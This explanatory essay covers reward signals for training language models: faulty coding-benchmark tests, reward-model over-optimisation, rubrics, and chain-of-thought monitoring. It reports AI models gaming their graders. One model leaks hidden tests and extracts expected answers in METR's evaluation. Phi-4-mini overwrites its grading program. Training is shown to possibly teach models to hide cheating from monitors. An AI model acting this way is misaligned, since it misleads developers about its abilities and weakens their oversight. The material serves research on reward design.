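Suppose a problem has 20 tests, one of which wrongly requires a function name that the description doesn't mention. One program in ten happens to use this name. At the start of training, 4% of the model's programs are correct, and another 6% have one bug that makes them fail exactly one of the other 19 tests. The rest fail many tests.

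| Tests needed to pass | Correct programs that pass (% of all outputs) | Faulty programs that pass (% of all outputs) | Groups of eight with at least one pass | Limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| 19 | 4% | 0.6% | 31% | 87% |
| 18 | 4% | 6% | 57% | 40% |

Requiring all 20 tests excludes every faulty program, but so few programs pass that the model would hardly learn. Those passes also reward using the unmentioned name. Requiring 19 gives ten times as many genuine passes but also lets some faulty programs pass. Repairing the faulty test would be better than either, because the 4% of programs that are correct would all pass and the faulty ones would still fail.

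A pass mark can also be too lenient. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted sums within a certain percentage of the right answer. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the reward did little to improve the model further. They then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The new grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final results were worse, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

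### Audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, a model sees a description and the existing code, and passes only if its changes satisfy all the tests, which it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

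In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, but these faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

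Some models could pass such tests because they had seen the published solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them contained details from the software's release notes, including the name of a parameter that the tests required. For such problems, a pass may be better evidence that a model remembers the solution than that it can program.

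OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. The faults included overly strict tests and incomplete coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose incomplete coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

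The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks. Even if all their failures were on broken tasks, about 10% of the tasks would be broken ones that they passed. Some of those passes may be genuine, but the benchmark cannot show which.

Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, so their faults distort scores without directly changing a model. In a training set, the same faults would affect what the model learns. If no solution can pass, the model learns nothing from the problem. If the tests require a name that the problem doesn't state, training reinforces guessing or remembering that name. If the tests cover too little, training reinforces incomplete solutions along with complete ones.

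Such faults are likely in training sets built from similar sources. OpenAI notes that programmers wrote the original tests to check one specific change, not to accept every valid solution. The audits don't show how common the faults are in training data, but Gupta and Joshi cite some evidence from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training AI agents. For at least 25% of the tasks, a program that searched for weaknesses found a solution known to be incorrect that passed the tests.

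### When a pass comes from cheating

A model can also pass by exploiting the testing system. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one case, the model submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

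METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need to complete the task. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR marked attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
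| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The interval that excludes cheating attempts is so wide partly because excluding them removes all the data for several long tasks.

This was also an evaluation, so METR could review attempts and compare ways of scoring them afterwards. During training, counting cheating as success makes it more likely by the same factor as honest solutions to the same problem. Counting it as failure discourages it, but only where the grader detects it. Leaving out cheating attempts avoids rewarding them but may leave little to learn from on the hardest tasks.

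In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The researchers then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied such shortcuts, and gave less credit to attempts in which the pattern was strong. This reduced cheating to 24.9% of attempts and raised the share of problems solved to 12.0%.

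## Learned reward models as training signals

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation is clear. For tasks like these, developers often train a reward model on people's judgements and then use its scores as rewards, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A reward model's score can be any number, so it can distinguish far more than two grades of answer. The extra grades can do harm in training, because some differences between scores are errors that the model being trained can learn to exploit. For a principal who already had the data, the only harm was the cost of grading.

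### Fitting scores to comparisons

The training data are usually comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and chooses the better one. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method, the developer takes a language model and adds a final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to the annotators' choices:

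P(annotator prefers answer 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If two answers have the same score, the model predicts an even split. If the scores differ by 1.1, it predicts that three in four annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2.2, nine in ten. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a high score means only that an answer is better than the alternatives.

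The gap between two answers' scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one to the other. Contract theory also bases its score on a ratio of probabilities, but it compares how likely a result is with and without the wanted behaviour. Suppose a developer wants a model to check its facts, and 60% of its answers sound confident whether it checks them or not. A confident tone then scores zero in contract theory. But if three in four annotators prefer confident answers, the reward model adds 1.1 for tone. If errors are hard to spot, so that only 60% of annotators prefer the checked answer, it adds 0.4 for checking. With the penalty from the last section at κ = 1, and if the two effects are additive, training would triple the odds of a confident tone but raise the odds of checked facts by only half.

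A single reward score also hides disagreement among annotators. Two answers get the same score if every annotator is indifferent between them, or if half strongly prefer one and half the other.

### Accuracy and spread

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training with an accurate reward model can still be very slow, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If all the answers the model being trained is likely to give have nearly the same score, the policy gradient is close to zero. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the scores' variance, so it grows tenfold if the variance shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

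Suppose a model gives three answers with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows.

| True worth of the answer | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 1 |

A ranks every pair correctly, while B gets one of the three pairs wrong. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the first small training step changes average true worth in proportion to

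Σ (true worth − its average) × (score − its average).

This is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, so true worth initially rises 25 times faster under B.

The order reverses if the algorithm divides the scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. The standard deviations are about 0.008 for A and 0.41 for B. Dividing by them makes the speed depend on the correlation between score and true worth instead of their covariance. The correlation is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A becomes twice as fast as B.

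In contract theory, A would be the better signal, because the principal chooses the payments separately and can make them as far apart as she likes. When a reward model's scores are used directly as rewards, the reward model fixes both the measurement and the payments. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help if they vary a lot between bad answers the model being trained never gives and very little between the answers it does give.

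Razin and colleagues' experiments show this. They put all their reward models on the same overall scale and used them to train a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. A stronger reward model provided the "true" reward. Some of the reward models had learned from comparisons of Pythia's own answers, and others from comparisons of an existing set of answers. Another ranked every pair perfectly, but the researchers had deliberately compressed its scores.

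| Reward | Variance over Pythia's answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the existing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from existing answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on Pythia's answers correlated at −0.28. There were only six models, and the compressed one was built to make this point, so accuracy needn't be a bad sign in general. An average of accuracy and variance predicted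 the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The advantage of a wide spread also fades with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. The best reward model can also differ between language models, since each gives different answers. Spread doesn't matter if the developer only uses the scores to pick the best of several answers, because that choice depends only on their ranking.

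Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, corrects for compressed scores but also enlarges errors. If a model's eight answers to a prompt are equally good, any differences between their scores are errors, and the division gives them as much influence as real differences in quality.

### Too much optimisation

When a model trains on a reward model's scores for long enough, its answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early study that measured this effect, known as over-optimisation. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and his co-authors used a large reward model in place of humans. They treated its "gold" scores as the true quality of an answer and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised against the smaller models, using either reinforcement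 learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The gold score changed by approximately

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

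Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early and did not produce better answers at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Part of the effect is ordinary selection. If a score is the sum of true worth and an independent error, choosing high scores selects for both. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. But selection with independent errors can never make the answers worse on average, so the decline must have another cause, such as larger errors among the unusual answers that training favours. In the theory's terms, the reward model learned how scores relate to worth for one distribution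 of answers, and training the agent then changed that distribution.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that update a language model directly from comparisons and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well. Answer length is one feature these methods exploit, but correcting for it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

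Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the largest possible gain is roughly

σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p reflects how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. The formula comes from a simple selection problem. The best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average, and picking it uses a divergence of about log N. Comparisons limit the gain in a similar way, since M of them can cover at most 2M answers and the developer knows nothing about the rest.

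This implies that the developer should optimise until K is about log(pM). If K is smaller, she gives up some of the possible gain, and if it is larger, she risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 40% and roughly doubles the divergence the data can support.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over this range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the annotators. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish sharply, but it does little to settle the exact formula. It also used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers rather than full reinforcement learning.

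### Do coarser scores help?

Rounding a reward model's scores might stop the model being trained from exploiting small errors in them. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave two correct answers very different scores: −1.3 for Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 for Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

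The proposed remedy, called clustering, groups answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. The algorithm scores each answer four times with random parts of the network switched off to roughly estimate the score's uncertainty. It then gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. The next table compares clustering with other methods on prompts that have several equally good answers. Two scores count as equal if they differ by no more than 10% of the spread for that prompt.

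| Reward | Skywork V1: good answer ranked above bad | Skywork V1: equal answers scored equally | GRM: good answer ranked above bad | GRM: equal answers scored equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| Extreme scores capped | 99.0% | 44.2% | 92.9% | 33.9% |
| Pass/fail at the median | 67.6% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 59.4% |
| Clustered | 97.4% | 52.5% | 82.6% | 78.5% |

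The pass/fail reward separated good answers from bad ones poorly because its pass mark was the median score, and good answers rarely make up exactly half of the total. A well-placed pass mark can do much better. Suppose answers are worth 0 or 1, and flattery adds 0.3 to the score. With raw scores, flattery always increases the reward. With a pass mark of 0.5, it never does, because bad answers still fail and good ones pass anyway. But if flattery adds 0.7, flattering bad answers pass and get a reward of 1, the same as good answers, whereas with raw scores they would get only 0.7. Coarser rewards therefore remove small errors but can magnify large ones.

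Viswanathan and colleagues also tested this in training. They built reward models from comparisons that mostly rewarded following instructions but sometimes rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the comparisons favoured hedging, a model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and got worse at following instructions. Clustering limited the hedging and preserved performance. Capping extreme scores worked well when only 10% of the comparisons favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%, perhaps because the caps then removed differences in correctness instead of the reward for hedging.

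Across four publicly available reward models, three benchmarks and two penalty strengths, clustering beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and was never significantly worse. This is a lenient standard, since each result comes from only three runs. In some cases, clustering only reduced the accuracy lost in training. With GRM and a weak penalty, accuracy on MATH problems was 47.2% before training, and fell to 39.5% with raw scores and 45.9% with clustering. With Skywork V2 and a stronger penalty, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% under clustering because one of the three runs failed.

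*Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar benefit in training a model for empathetic conversation. Its reward model estimated the probability that an answer was better than a reference answer. Turning this probability into a discrete reward gave better results than using it directly, and the trained model took longer to start exploiting the reward model's errors.

A delay may mean only that the model is learning more slowly, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discrete rewards could cause this. As with pass/fail tests, a group of answers with identical rewards produces no update. This helps if the answers are equally good, but if the reward has hidden a real difference, the model can't learn from it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) distinguishes slower learning from reduced exploitation by tracking both the training reward and the gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger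 grader. An effective remedy should shrink the gap without hindering growth in the training reward.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides quality into a list of criteria, such as "recommends seeing a doctor" or "states the correct dose". A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The reward can therefore take many values, even though each criterion is pass/fail.

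Because the reward is a sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a crucial one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five minor details. An answer with all the details but no ambulance gets 10 of the 15 points, while one with the ambulance and only two details gets 9. The developer can avoid this by grouping criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, like the earlier inspection that paid a bonus only for passing every check.

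In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's progress under a rubric came from the grader's mistakes. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but that all three leading models on a panel rejected.

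| Grader | Medical: new credits that the panel rejected | Science: new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. These averages greatly understated its error rate on what the model was learning to do. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

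Both graders made similar mistakes. In about a third of them, the graders accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the rest, they gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a related but different point.

A better grader didn't solve the whole problem, because a rubric can leave things out. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, which a model can add even when other parts of its answer are false.

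*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that exploitation often happens because developers compress complex goals into a single number, and it recommends more detailed signals, including rubrics. Developers can follow this advice and still use coarser scores, as Viswanathan and colleagues propose, by measuring more aspects of an answer and then ignoring small differences in the resulting score. Li and Yang's optimal contract likewise combines detailed data into one score and then divides that score into a few grades.

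### Graders that don't see the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can reveal whether a model solved a problem properly or cheated. By the informativeness principle, a grader should use this evidence, but OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning to preserve monitorability, according to its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive.

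The argument is that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are honest and pass. Another 10% pass by cheating, and nine in ten of these mention the cheating in the chain of thought. The rest fail. Training multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor. Once nearly every attempt passes, the results are as follows.

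| Grader | Honest | Cheats openly | Cheats without mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the answer | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Also sees the reasoning and fails open cheating | 91% | 0% | 9% |

The grader that sees the reasoning prevents most of the cheating, but a monitor can no longer detect any of the rest, and there is more hidden cheating than before. With the other grader, half of all attempts involve cheating, but nine in ten of those are easy to find, so the developer can repair the test that the model exploited and train again.

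A grader that cannot see the reasoning therefore makes more mistakes, rewards sound answers reached through faulty arguments, and reinforces cheating until somebody acts on what the monitor finds. Withholding the reasoning makes sense only if the developer acts on those findings and keeps them out of the reward. Unlike a principal who hides the weights in a contract but still uses every measure to set pay, the developer leaves the reasoning out of the reward so that it stays reliable for monitoring.

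The rule is also easy to break by mistake. OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought during a limited part of some released models' training. It corrected the reward process and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI has also found that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't meaningfully reduce monitorability. These findings suggest that limited exposure does little damage, but they can't show what would happen if graders routinely penalised bad reasoning.

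### Who checks the annotators?

The comparisons used to train a reward model also depend on hidden effort. An annotator paid per label can save time by not reading the answers. In the earlier study of annotators' pay, Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of checking the annotators' work.

An expert can check annotators by labeling some of the same pairs, but careful people often disagree about which answer is better, so disagreeing with the expert is weak evidence of carelessness. If careful annotators and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing the same preferred answer on every pair, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while one who guesses agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels to identify careless annotators with reasonable reliability. For an annotator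 who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well have the expert do the labeling.

The alternative is to repeat some pairs, as in the pay schemes described earlier. If a careful annotator repeats the same choice 99% of the time, this test separates care from guessing far better, however much people disagree with each other. The value of each check depends on its Fisher information, which for an annotator who judges a share η of pairs carefully is

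c²/(1 − c²η²),

where c is 0.16 for the expert's check in this example and 0.98 for the repeated pairs. At η = 0.9, one repeated pair is worth about 165 expert checks, so a company that uses linear pay needs that many times fewer checks to get equally close to the ideal result.

However, the model assumes that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass the repeated-pair test perfectly without reading anything, and would also do more damage to the reward model than one who chooses at random. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer one answer to another. If a fifth of the labels are random, the share of labels favouring that answer falls to 82%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. The ranking stays the same, and an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation can correct for a uniformly smaller gap. But if a fifth of the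 labels always favour the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't fix it. A company that relies on repeated pairs therefore still needs some expert checks, especially on pairs where the shorter answer is clearly better.
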